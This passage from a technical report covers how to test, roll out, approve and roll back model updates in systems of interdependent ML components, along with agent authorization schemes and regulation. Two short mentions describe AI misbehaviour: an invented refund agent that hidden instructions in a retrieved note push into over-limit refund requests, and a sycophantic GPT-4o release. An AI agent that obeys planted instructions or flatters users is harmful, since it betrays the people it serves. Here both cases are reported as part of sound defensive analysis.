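A system may need testing again even when no model has changed. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, one pipeline ranked documents best in collections of 5,000 and 15,000, while another was best from 25,000 onwards and 13.7% better at 200,000. A growing collection could therefore change which pipeline is best without any update. When a model does change, stored data also belongs in the test. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing a new model on the memories that the old one wrote.

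### Choosing tests for a language-model system

You can estimate where an upgrade will matter by changing each component slightly and measuring the effect on the final result. In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on six language-model workflows. They wrote up to ten variations of each agent's prompt, ran the whole workflow with each, and calculated how strongly its score responded. Ranking the agents by this response matched fairly well with ranking them by the gain from upgrading their models. The rank correlation averaged between 0.71 and 0.80 for five different upgrades, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Upgrading the top-ranked agent gained 7.6 to 16.4 points, about twice as much as upgrading one at random.

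Unlike the robot study's single-module test, this method works for components that can't do the whole task alone. But Mao and colleagues were looking for the most promising upgrade. Their score measures how strongly the system responds, so a high rank could also mean that a bad update would do a lot of harm. They haven't tested whether a low rank makes it safe to skip a test.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) chooses among test cases instead of components. The method groups cases with similar content so that the old version mostly passes or mostly fails each group. It runs a few cases from each group on the new version, uses the logs to estimate how much more likely failure has become, and ranks the groups by that estimate. The team then runs the remaining cases in the highest-ranked groups. After changes to prompts and models, this found regressions sooner than running the cases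 in random order, but the paper tested it only on systems that repair software. Because the ranking is a prediction, a team that stops partway down the list can miss a regression.

The cost of repeated runs varies widely. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a 10-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, testing one update would cost $25,000 to $75,000. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. Bhardwaj tested a tool he wrote himself, so his claims of large savings need independent confirmation. He also proposes allowing a third verdict, "inconclusive", which is useful with any tool. It would suit the robot updates that changed the success rate by only a few points, because more episodes are needed to judge whether those updates made the robot better or worse.

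Replaying saved outputs can reduce the computation each run needs. *Chronicle* (2026) records an agent's run, then executes new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the recording. It was built to check code fixes, and its benchmark contains only six recorded failures. After a model update, a team could safely replay the saved outputs of components upstream of the new model, provided no loop leads back to them, because the update can't have changed those outputs. Everything downstream has to run again because its saved outputs may be out of date.

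## How can a model be updated without disturbing what depends on it?

Retesting shows which compositions an update harms, but it doesn't prevent the harm. A model's owners can prevent some of it by training the new version to suit its existing consumers. They can also keep the old version running until those consumers are ready to switch. Every option has a drawback, usually lower accuracy, more storage or more computing time.

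### Scoring the new model with the old classifier

Backward-compatible training began with image search. A face-search service stores one vector per photo, and a new model's vectors normally can't be compared with the old ones. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained a new model whose vectors can be compared directly with those already stored.

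A face-embedding model learns together with a classifier that reads each vector and names the person. Shen and colleagues kept the old model's classifier and added it to the new model's loss:

total loss = L(C_new, E_new; T_new) + λ × L(C_old, E_new; T_comp)

L(C, E; T) is high when classifier C, using vectors from model E, assigns low probability to the correct person in the photos in T. The first term is ordinary training, in which the new model and its own classifier learn from the new photos, T_new. The second term gives the new model's vectors to the old classifier, which stays frozen, so only the new embedding model can change to reduce this term. λ sets how much compatibility counts, and T_comp is the set of photos used to enforce it. For people the old classifier was not trained on, Shen and colleagues averaged the old model's vectors for each person and used the average as that person's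 classifier weights.

The old classifier associates each person with a direction, and the old vectors for that person lie close to that direction. New vectors that the same classifier classifies correctly must also lie near it, so the old and new vectors can be compared.

In the main test, the old model had learned from half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photos, and the new one learned from all of them. The scores show how many true matches each combination found at a fixed rate of false alarms:

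| Model for the query | Stored vectors | Checking a pair of faces | Searching a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | old | 77.86% | 59.34% |
| New, ordinary training | old | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New, penalised for distance from the old vectors | old | 3.10% | 0.50% |
| New, compatible training | old | 80.25% | 67.23% |
| New, compatible training | re-encoded with the same model | 85.36% | 73.86% |
| New, ordinary training | re-encoded with the same model | 86.96% | 76.88% |

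The compatible model improved results on both tasks before anyone re-encoded a photo. But even with every photo re-encoded, it scored 1.6 and 3.0 points below the model trained without regard to compatibility (last two rows).

The method failed when the old and new models used very different training losses, and when the new model could output only non-negative numbers. It also helped little when the update was small. When the old model had already been trained on 90% of the data, using the new one for queries barely changed the pair-checking score (86.58% before, 86.27% after). Shen and colleagues count an update as compatible if the average score rises, so a compatible update can still cause negative flips.

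### When nobody knows the consumers

Face search has one known use for its vectors. Hu and colleagues considered a company in which other teams use an embedding model's vectors for tasks its owners never planned. They trained each new version together with a matrix, W, that converts its vectors back into the previous version's space. For version k, with vectors z_k, the loss is

loss on the model's own task + λ × average of |W_k z_k − z_(k−1)|²

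The new vectors can therefore differ from the old ones, as long as a matrix can map them back. After the axis swap in the mail example, W would swap the two numbers back.

A consumer built for version 0 can still use version 2 by applying both matrices. The resulting error is

W_1 W_2 z_2 − z_0 = (W_1 z_1 − z_0) + W_1 (W_2 z_2 − z_1)

The first bracket is the error from the first conversion, and the second is the error from the second conversion, which W_1 then multiplies. If W_1 triples values in some direction, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.03. Hu and colleagues therefore also penalised each new error after multiplying it by the older matrices. This penalty needs only the stored matrices, so the company can delete the old models and their vectors.

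They tested the method in their Amazon experiment, which covered musical instruments, video games and groceries. The first version learned from the earliest half of the reviews, and a new version followed after each further tenth. The table gives average losses relative to a company that keeps every version running:

| Method | Loss on the model's own task | Loss for old consumers |
|---|---|---|
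| Matrix fitted after training | none | 6–10% |
| Distance penalty, no matrix | 9–11% | 0.3–0.8% |
| Matrix trained with the model, including the multiplied errors | 3.0–3.4% | 0.1–0.7% |

Without correction, old consumers lost 22% to 31%. The unconstrained model placed only 8% to 13% of the products users went on to review among its 50 suggestions, so the 3% relative drop was less than half a percentage point in absolute terms.

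The distance penalty kept old consumers working in this study, although it had failed almost completely in Shen and colleagues' face tests. Those tests were stricter, and the two studies may have weighted the penalty differently, so its failure on faces doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

Old consumers did slightly worse even with the best method, so that method narrowly misses the strict definition of backward compatibility. They also gain nothing from the update, because the matrix gives them an approximation of the old vectors. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) provides some evidence that this approach works in a live service. It describes a linear conversion of the same kind and reports no loss in online A/B tests, though it gives no figures.

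### What has changed since

Researchers are still designing new training methods. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025), for example, aligns old and new vectors in hyperbolic (negatively curved) space. But many teams now download or rent their embedding models, so they can't change how those models are trained. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) points out that earlier methods would require these teams to retrain the model, which is expensive and may make it less capable. It instead trains a small adapter on top of the finished model.

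Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter should be judged by whether it beats the old model, since that is what a company wants to know. Papers instead usually report how much of the new model's quality the adapter keeps. In one upgrade the team tested, the old model found 83.35% of the relevant documents and the new one found 88.05%, so an adapter had to keep 94.7% of the new model's quality to be worth using. The best of five kinds kept 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model only once, by less than half a percentage point.

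In contrast, *RELAY* (Wang, Qin and Zhang, 2026) found that the multi-modal adapter beat the old model in all three upgrades it tested, by 2.9 to 4.5 points. Its tests used captions to search for images, and the old models had only 68% to 82% of the new models' quality, compared with 92% to 99% in the upgrades that Zhao and colleagues studied. An adapter that keeps 88% of the new model's quality would therefore beat the old model in the image tests but do worse than the old model in Zhao and colleagues' text tests.

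Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall sharply partway through a gradual index rebuild. In the face experiments, accuracy had risen steadily as new vectors replaced old ones. But in an upgrade from CLIP to a newer model, one compatible method ranked the correct image first for 61.27% of captions on the old index, 13.81% with only 10% of the images re-encoded, and 72.32% on the rebuilt index. Tests at only the start and end of the migration would have missed the drop. The new vectors tended to receive higher similarity scores, so they pushed correct images with old vectors down the list.

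Calibrating the scores separately for each version raised the 13.81% to 61.42% without changing any vectors. Wang and colleagues used known matches to fit a curve that converts each version's scores to a common scale. The curve never falls, so it preserves the order among documents of the same version and affects only comparisons between versions. Calibration raised the average over the rebuild in 33 of 39 cases and lowered it in the other six.

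The paper's own method, RELAY, first trains the query model to search the old index, then freezes it and trains the document model to work with it. One query vector can then search both old and new documents. Search scores improved by 8.7 to 10.2 points before anyone re-encoded an image. RELAY still needed calibration in the CLIP upgrade. Its lowest measured score during the rebuild was 36.60% without calibration, below the old system's 50.09%, and 58.99% with calibration. Most comparisons used a single training run per method.

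### Training against negative flips

To reduce negative flips in image models, Yan and colleagues used a form of distillation that gives extra weight to the old model's successes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of w(x) × distance between the new and old outputs for x

The weight w(x) is larger when the old model got example x right. If K's owners set it to 6 for messages K got right and 1 for the rest, the penalty on K's successor for moving away from a correct answer is six times the penalty for moving the same distance from a wrong one. With equal weights, the loss would push the successor toward K's mistakes as strongly as toward K's correct answers.

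Xie and colleagues applied distillation to language models that classify text. They also studied ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. An ensemble can reduce flips because one model's odd mistakes have less effect on the combined output, but the company has to run every model in it.

A model that writes free text is harder to train this way, because the loss depends on which old answers were right, and a reply to an angry customer has no answer key, unlike a mathematics problem. The training also protects only cases similar to its examples, and a provider's customers can't use it because they don't train the model. The same weighting doesn't directly suit E, because no vector is right or wrong by itself. E's owners could instead use a frozen copy of K as the old classifier in the compatible-training loss, which would penalise new vectors that K misclassifies.

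### Fixing what an output means

Owners can also keep some property of the output constant and leave the model otherwise free to change. Wu and colleagues suggested calibration and whitening for this purpose.

If K's owners calibrate every version, about 80% of the messages that score 0.80 will be complaints, whichever version is running. R's threshold then keeps its meaning, but the number of messages above it can still change. A new K that separates complaints better may put 700 messages a day above 0.80 where the old one put 600, even if both are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone can't keep the workload within a limit on staff time.

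Whitening equalises variance and removes correlations, so it would undo a change of scale, which caused one of the search failures that Paul and Nandy describe. It can't fix the axis swap, because whitened vectors remain white after any rotation or swap of axes. Even if the outputs of E and E′ were whitened, K would still receive the two numbers in the wrong order.

A written contract can cover more. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a doctoral research plan at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, proposes "seam contracts" for places where a rule or planner acts on a trained model's output. A contract between K and R could contain the plan's four elements:

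- A schema would require a score from 0 to 1, K's version, a calibration identifier and a timestamp.
- A versioned set of constraints would state how accurate the calibration must be, how old a score may be and who is responsible for each condition.
- A monitor would check the constraints during operation and send a message to staff if one failed.
- A decision trace would record the contract version, the checks and the result.

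The monitor can check a timestamp at once, but checking calibration takes a batch of labelled messages. Schuler also warns that a new model can keep the schema and still change its calibration or its pattern of errors, so R still needs retesting even when the contract is unchanged. The plan has no results yet, so nobody knows whether such contracts catch enough problems to justify writing and maintaining them. For K and R, the discussion beforehand might be the most useful part, because someone would have to write down why R's threshold is 0.80.

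### Keeping the old version running

Pinning a consumer to a fixed version keeps its input from changing. If K stays pinned to E while S moves to E′, K gives the same scores as before, but the company has to run both embedding models on every message. With five pinned versions, 10,000 messages a day would require 50,000 encodings.

Companies usually update a search index with a *blue–green* rebuild. They keep the old index running while they build and check a second one, then switch all searches to it. Zhao and colleagues note that this doubles the storage and requires adding every new document to both indexes. Re-encoding hundreds of millions of documents also takes days on specialised chips.

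The company can get some of the benefit sooner by using the old index to find 50 candidates for each query, then encoding and re-sorting only those with the new model. In a test on a million passages, this came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's full recall after encoding 26% of the collection. Early searches were slower because encoding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card. The company still has to encode the remaining 74% before it can retire the old index, so this method spreads out the work without reducing it. Compatible training can avoid that work, but search quality is lower for as long as the old vectors remain.

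The other option is to rebuild every consumer and switch them all together. This lets the whole system use the new model, but every team has to be ready on the same day. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* reports that moving consumers to new embeddings often takes months or even quarters, and Hu and colleagues say it can take years. Undeclared consumers will not be included in the switch.

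### Choosing an option for E

The mail company could handle the update from E to E′ in several ways:

| Option | K and R | S | F and D | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep E everywhere | no change | no change | no change | nobody benefits from E′ |
| Train E′ with a matrix back to E | almost no change | the old index still works | little change | E′ is slightly worse at its own task |
| Give E′ to S and leave K on E | no change | better after the rebuild | no change | two models, and two indexes during the rebuild |
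| Switch everything together | retrain K, reset R's threshold | rebuild | retrain F; D changes without warning | all teams have to coordinate |

The matrix protects dashboard D even though nobody knows the dashboard exists, because D depends on E only through K. The protection is only approximate. The late-refund message had the vector (0.95, 0.12) and a score of 0.83. If the matrix returns (0.93, 0.14), each number is off by only 0.02, but the score falls to 0.79 and R no longer sends the message to staff.

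F learns from R's daily counts, but if everything is switched together, no counts from the new system exist on the day of the switch. The company could run E′ and the retrained K on the past four weeks of messages, count how many R would have sent to staff, and train F on those counts.

Running two embedding models looks best for this company. The second costs little at 10,000 messages a day, and S can improve without affecting K. K's owners can then retrain on E′ when they have time, reset R's threshold and tell the company to turn E off. A retailer with billions of stored vectors might prefer the matrix, because keeping a second set of vectors would cost far more.

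### Does compatibility preserve old mistakes?

A compatible model gives up some improvement to stay close to its predecessor, as the losses of 1.6 and 3.0 points on faces show. It can also leave downstream models unable to distinguish inputs that the old model confused. Suppose E gives overdue and ordinary refunds nearly identical vectors, while E′ separates them clearly. A matrix that faithfully reproduces E's vectors will make them nearly identical again, so K still can't tell the two kinds of refund apart.

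The usual reply is that compatibility only has to last for a transition period, and results from Wang and colleagues support this. Once RELAY had rebuilt the index, they removed the part of the query model that fitted it to the old vectors, then retrained the model on the new ones. In the CLIP upgrade, removing that part lowered the score from 69.22% to 67.39%, and retraining raised it to 72.18%. In all three upgrades, the final system came within a percentage point of one trained without a compatibility requirement.

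That reply is weaker if every new version has to be compatible with the one before. Shen and colleagues trained a chain of three face models this way. The third searched the first model's vectors better than the first model did, although it had never been trained against them directly. But the second model scored 75.96% on its own vectors, compared with 77.86% for an unconstrained model trained on the same data. Each new version in such a chain may perform worse than it would without the constraint.

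A transition also ends only when somebody turns the old version off. If K's owners have no deadline to stop using E, the company may still be running both models years later. Before starting a transition, the company should check whether the new model is enough of an improvement to justify one. In two of the upgrades that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old and new models differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so skipping the update would have made almost no difference to performance.

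## How can an update be approved path by path?

E's owners can usually release E′ whenever they like, because they control the code and the servers. Whether K's owners can accept the resulting scores is a separate decision that needs different information. E's owners know how E′ performs on its own test, while R's owners know that staff can handle 600 messages a day. If the company asks for a single sign-off on "the E′ release", it will probably get permission to change E without anyone having accepted the effect on R.

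### A procedure, worked for E′

The procedure below combines steps from the mapping, testing and compatibility work described earlier and from three designs published in 2026. No source describes the whole procedure, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the versions. Write down the exact version of every component in the old and the proposed composition, including thresholds, prompts and indexes. If R's owners change the threshold halfway through the review, the earlier tests describe a system that nobody will run.
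2. Search the dependency map from the updated component to get the reachable set.
3. Mark every path as blocked, tested or accepted untested. A path is blocked if something stops the change from travelling along it. It is tested if somebody compared the consumer's behaviour under both versions and the result met a limit set beforehand. Any other path is accepted untested, and a named person has to take responsibility for it.
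4. Get consent from the owner of each consumer. Record who agreed, what evidence they saw and when the consent expires.
5. Release in stages, with a limit at each stage that stops the release.
6. Before the first stage, prepare a rollback that also covers data and models derived from the new outputs.

Suppose the mail company follows the plan of running two embedding models for a while. It first moves the search index S to E′ and leaves the classifier K on E. Later it moves K as well, after retraining it on vectors from E′. Each release needs its own marks:

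| Path | First release (S moves) | Second release (K moves) |
|---|---|---|
| E → S | tested on past searches | no further change |
| E → K | blocked, because K stays on E | tested on labelled messages |
| E → K → R | blocked | tested by counting messages sent to staff |
| E → K → R → F | blocked | tested by replaying four weeks of messages |
| E → K → D | blocked | accepted untested by D's department |
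| S → staff replies → customers' next messages | accepted untested | accepted untested |

The blocks in the first release need a test too. K's owners can score the same few hundred stored messages before and after the release. Neither E nor K has changed, so every score should match apart from tiny rounding differences. If any score differs by more than that, K is probably receiving vectors from E′.

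For the path to S, the limit determines how many searches to test. Suppose S's owners will accept E′ only if it loses fewer than 1% of the legal-threat cases that the old search found. If n test searches lose none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the resulting numbers as 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At five legal threats a day, 299 cases take about two months to collect. A single loss among the 299 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 searches in total, with no further losses, to bring it back under 1%. The calculation assumes that the test searches are independent and resemble real ones.

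D's department may refuse consent or never answer. If it refuses, K's owners can keep the old K running for the dashboard, delay the release, or take the dispute to someone with authority over both teams. If it never answers, counting silence as consent means that asking achieves little, but counting it as refusal can let an abandoned dashboard block E′ forever. It seems better to set a deadline, after which a named manager accepts the risk or pays to keep D on the old version.

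The stages also have to last about four weeks, because F takes that long to absorb a change in R's counts.

### Undoing what the new version left behind

Restoring the old model is the easy part of a rollback. Suppose K′, the retrained classifier, goes live and R sends 700 messages a day to staff, where the replay had predicted 600. After two weeks the company restores the old K and its threshold. As in the recalibration example, R recovers at once, but F still averages in the two weeks of higher counts:

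| Week | R's messages per day | F's forecast per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3, first week after the rollback | 600 | 650 |
| 4 | 600 | 650 |
| 5 | 600 | 650 |
| 6 | 600 | 625 |
| 7 | 600 | 600 |

The company would schedule too many staff for four weeks after withdrawing a model that had run for only two weeks. To avoid this, it can run the messages from those two weeks through the old E and K, then retrain F on the corrected counts. It can do this only if it kept the messages and both old models.

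Engineers can find everything that needs this treatment by searching the map again from K′, following the training edges and checking which jobs ran while K′ was live. They also need a version label on every stored score, vector and count to tell which ones came from K′.

Srivastava sorts an agent's actions by how easily one can reverse them, and the same classes are useful for planning a rollback:

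| Left behind by the new version | How reversible | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of new messages in S | automatically, if the company also adds them to the old index | keep both indexes up to date |
| Scores in the log that D reads | with some effort | store K's version beside each score |
| F's parameters | with some effort | keep the messages and the earlier copy of F |
| Replies already sent to customers | irreversible | limit how many customers each stage reaches |

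If the company stops adding messages to the old index after the first release and rolls back two weeks later, it has to encode 140,000 messages with E before search works fully again. A distilled student model could be harder to repair. If its training run used K′'s scores, the company has to retrain it or restore an earlier copy, and another team may already have built something on the student.

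### Linking test results to the components behind them

Each approval rests on test results, and a later update can invalidate those results without anyone noticing. Srivastava's R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is a method for tracking this. It separates the test result, the judgement of what the result supports, and the decision to deploy, so a passed test doesn't authorise a release by itself.

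The part that matters most here is a register of evidence. Each entry names a claim, the test behind it, the exact versions tested, an expiry date and the components the test relied on. The entry also rates each of those components as critical, relevant or peripheral. When one of them changes, a table gives the consequence:

| How far the test relied on the component | Patch | Minor update | Major update |
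|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | review | retest | invalid |
| Relevant | no effect | review | retest |
| Peripheral | no effect | no effect | review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a deadline, but it can't support new decisions. If evidence becomes invalid, its claim goes back to "unresolved". Any approval that depended on that evidence ends, and whoever granted it has to reconsider it.

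For the mail company, the test of K's accuracy relied critically on E, so a major update to E invalidates that test. The company wouldn't have to repeat a test of whether R writes its daily counts to the right table, because that test doesn't involve E. This takes less work than retesting everything after every change.

One problem with a learning update is that somebody has to label it as a patch, a minor update or a major one before running the tests. A brief fine-tune might look like a patch and still change how K treats refunds. It would be safer to treat every learning update as major until a comparison of outputs justifies a smaller label.

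Second, only the dependencies listed in an entry count. If the entry for R's workload test lists K but not E, the test result is still treated as valid after E is replaced, although E can change how many messages reach staff. The company could fill in the entries from its map, so that a test of any component automatically lists everything upstream of it. An entry that lists no dependencies goes to retest after any change larger than a patch. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help when an entry lists only some of its dependencies.

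Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Instructions hidden in a retrieved note led the agent to request an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials. None of 25 forced attempts completed such a refund, but the true rate could still have been as high as 13.7%, above the 10% allowed, so the claim stayed unresolved. After the fictional company added a separate check on the server, none of 60 attempts succeeded, lowering the upper bound to 6%. A major model change would invalidate this evidence, but a small prompt edit would not.

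All those counts are invented. A script recomputes the statistics and the consequences of each change, using dependency ratings that Srivastava reconstructed to reproduce a table he had already published. So the example shows that one can follow the rules from start to finish. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method on a real system and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost.

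### When an update changes what an agent may do

Some consumers act on their own. Suppose the mail company has an agent that can refund up to $50 without asking anyone, because tests with the old K showed that the agent rarely paid the wrong customer. When K′ replaces K, the agent's own model, instructions and password stay the same, but the tests that justified the $50 limit may no longer apply.

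*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes ACCA, a system that recalculates an agent's authority in such cases. ACCA distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. The tests with the old K are still valid because they are a genuine record of what happened, but they no longer apply because they don't describe the system in use.

ACCA then separates two kinds of change. A change is *authorization-relevant* if it could affect the agent's authority, the evidence for it or the approval of a particular action. It is *authority-material* if the agent's authority is different after the system re-examines the evidence. Replacing K is relevant because the tests depended on K. If new tests with K′ still support the $50 limit, the change isn't material and the agent carries on as before. If they support only $20, the agent's limit drops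 and the change is material. This distinction resembles the one between the reachable set and the affected set, but it applies to permissions.

An approval can also become outdated before the action is carried out. The agent may have approved a $40 refund just before the limit fell, with the payment still waiting in a queue. ACCA numbers each state of an agent's authority and attaches the current number to every approved action. When the authority changes, the number goes up, and the gateway rejects the waiting refund because it carries the old one. The agent can then ask for approval again under the new limit.

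Shajari tested a prototype built on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one test, the market moved outside the conditions the evidence covered. The agent lost permission to trade live and its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, although nobody had changed the agent. It regained both the permission and the higher limit when the market returned to those conditions. In another test, replacing the trading model reduced the agent's authority, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The gateway also stopped an order approved under an outdated state before it reached the broker.

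These regression tests checked whether a program follows its own rules, and it did. They don't show whether the rules would prevent harm. Shajari didn't test a relevant change that leaves authority as it was, which may be the most common case for routine model updates. He also didn't test online learning, or a real broker that might execute an order between the check and the trade.

Recalculating authority appears to take negligible time. It took about 3.6 microseconds in a related configuration, not the trading one. Most of the delay would come from running new tests on K′, which that figure excludes.

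### Permission for exact versions only

A stricter approach is to let permission lapse whenever anything it depends on changes. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this to agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and other files that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task.

In one example, a user allows version 1.3 of a payment skill to pay one supplier. The skill relies on version 2.1 of a helper and automatically adopts newer versions. Version 2.2 of the helper sends data to an analytics service and changes who receives the money. The payment skill's own folder and digital signature remain unchanged, so a check of the folder finds nothing wrong.

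Their system, ClosureBound, works as follows:

1. It lists everything the skill depends on, directly or indirectly, including files, packages, other skills, models and outside services.
2. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint from the exact versions and the connections between them.
3. It ties the user's permission to that fingerprint and to a limit on what the skill may do.
4. Just before the action takes effect, it builds the list again and compares the fingerprints. If they differ, or if it can't identify some dependency, the action doesn't go ahead. A legitimate new version needs a new permission.

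Zhu and Wang wrote 40 test cases, of which 32 contained an unsafe action and 8 were harmless. They compared the full system with weaker versions of it:

| What the check covers | Unsafe actions allowed, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The skill's own folder | 26 |
| All dependencies, once, when the skill loads | 20 |
| All dependencies and the planned action, but with no second check | 8 |
| All of these, checked again just before the action takes effect | 0 |

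The full system also handled all 8 harmless cases correctly. The same people designed the cases and the system, so a perfect score was expected. They warn against reading the counts as accuracy. The table is more useful for showing what each omission lets through. Zhu and Wang kept the implementation private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests.

Their survey of real skills is better evidence that the problem exists. It covered 549 public skills from two collections, one published by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. Of the 526 skills with extra files, only 21 named all of them in their main instructions. In a separate count, 67 skills linked to material outside their own folder. None had a field declaring its dependencies, which the current format doesn't require. The survey only searched the text, so it can't show which files an agent would load in use. Still, someone who approved these skills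 by reading only the main file would often miss part of what they were approving.

Every learning update counts as a change, as it does for a test selector that tracks weight files, so even a harmless one needs a new permission. ClosureBound can also miss an update behind a fixed service address if the provider doesn't publish the model's version. Zhu and Wang therefore let a company reject such weak evidence for risky actions like payments.

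### What regulators ask for

Regulators already require some developers to assess changes, but they mostly ask about the regulated product and less about whatever reads its output.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get certain future changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 for devices with AI software, a plan describes the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their expected impact. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make changes that follow it without a new submission. The impact assessment should cover how one modification affects another, what they do together and how they affect the device's other functions. In this report's terms, that means following paths inside the device. A separate hospital program that reads the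 device's score isn't one of the device's functions, so a maker could complete the assessment without considering that program.

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a high-risk system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

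Neither provision directly requires an assessment of how a change affects other systems. Elsewhere, the Act requires the technical documentation to describe how the system interacts with outside software, including other AI systems, where applicable. It also requires monitoring after release to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A provider might therefore discover through monitoring that an update harmed a consumer, without having had to consult that consumer beforehand. Developers should check both the FDA guidance and the Act for amendments since 2024.

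Bank supervisors came closest to addressing the whole chain. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, told US banks to consider risk from individual models and in aggregate. It listed interactions and dependencies among models as a source of aggregate risk, along with shared data and assumptions. But on 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other supervisors and expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, one of those supervisors, describes the new approach as risk-based in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank can no longer rely on the 2011 wording about dependencies and should check the new text for what applies instead.

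The new guidance also omits models in the middle of many chains. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, and Srivastava traces the exclusion to a footnote. If a bank ran the mail system, the guidance would cover K and F but not the language model that summarises messages or the one that drafts replies. An update to the summariser could still change a covered model's input, and a bank that reviewed only the covered models might never examine that update.

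### An approval is only as good as the map

If the edge from K to D is missing, nobody asks D's department for consent, yet the approval looks complete. All three designs have this weakness. In Shajari's test, the dashboard theme had no effect because no evidence listed it as a dependency. ACCA would also have ignored it if it had mattered but somebody had forgotten to list it. Zhu and Wang prove that a changed dependency can't use an old permission, but they assume that the list contains every relevant dependency.

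One way to handle unknown dependencies is to treat them as failures. ClosureBound refuses an action when it can't resolve a dependency, and a company can do something similar by giving a new version only to registered consumers. A dashboard that hasn't registered then keeps receiving the old scores or stops with an error. Where a component's contents are too complicated to list, Zhu and Wang suggest fixing a larger unit around it, such as a sealed software container with a known version. This protects against changes inside the container but doesn't show which consumers read its output.

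Staged releases also help, because they limit how many people an unmapped path can affect before somebody complains. Neither measure does much about feedback through customers, so the table for E′ lists that path as accepted untested. That way, whoever approves the release at least knows that nobody has checked it.

Consent can also become a formality if K's owners approve every update to E because the last twenty caused no trouble. Srivastava would count human review as a safeguard only if it has been tested by inserting known errors into a realistic workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. The mail company could include a deliberately damaged version of E among the updates sent for approval. This would take some staff time, but without such a test the company doesn't know whether its reviewers would catch a bad update.

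### Small updates that add up

An update can pass every check and still be one step in a long drift. Suppose K's owners accept any update that moves a score by at most 0.02, and each new version of E lowers the score of the late-refund message by 0.01:

| Version of E | Score | Change from the previous version | Change from the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | – | – |
| Second | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
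| Third | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Fifth | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Every update is within the limit, but the fifth version takes the message below R's threshold of 0.80. If K's owners had applied the same limit to the total change since the first version, they would have stopped at the fourth, while the message still reached staff. The robot study's selector has the same weakness because it allows a fall of 5 percentage points per update. Ten updates that each caused a 4-point fall would all pass, for a total fall of 40 points.

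R-BED doesn't model cumulative change. In its table, a patch to a component that a test rates as "relevant" has no effect on the evidence, whether it is the first patch or the fiftieth. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change. The FDA's question about the combined impact of all planned modifications addresses the same problem, but only for changes that the maker has listed in advance.

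A fixed reference version is the simplest remedy, but it eventually has to be replaced. After two years of real improvements, nearly every good update will differ enough from the reference to set off the alarm. Choosing a new reference means accepting all the drift since the old one was chosen, so the company should treat the choice as a separate approval and get consent from the same consumers.

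### Systems that never stop learning

If E learned from each hour's messages, it would have 168 new versions a week. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each one, the reviews would take 84 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs, and most versions would be out of use by the time someone reviewed them.

The usual approach is to approve limits in advance and let a program check each version against them. The mail company could store 2,000 messages and require every new version of E to meet two conditions. R's decisions may differ from those under the reference version on at most 1% of the stored messages, and the expected number of messages for staff must stay between 550 and 650 a day. A version that breaks either limit doesn't go live. People investigate the versions that fail and, perhaps every few months, review the limits.

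Such limits protect only the properties they cover. A random sample of 2,000 messages typically contains one legal threat, and a version could mishandle it and still pass, so the company needs a separate set of legal threats with its own limit. Even then, the company would miss problems with properties that nobody thought to measure, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Zhu and Wang allow a permission to cover a range of versions if somebody has checked the range against a description of what compatible versions may do. An instruction to use the latest version doesn't qualify. Renewal can be automatic if an existing policy covers the new version, but the system still issues a new permission tied to the new fingerprint, so there is a record of what ran and when.

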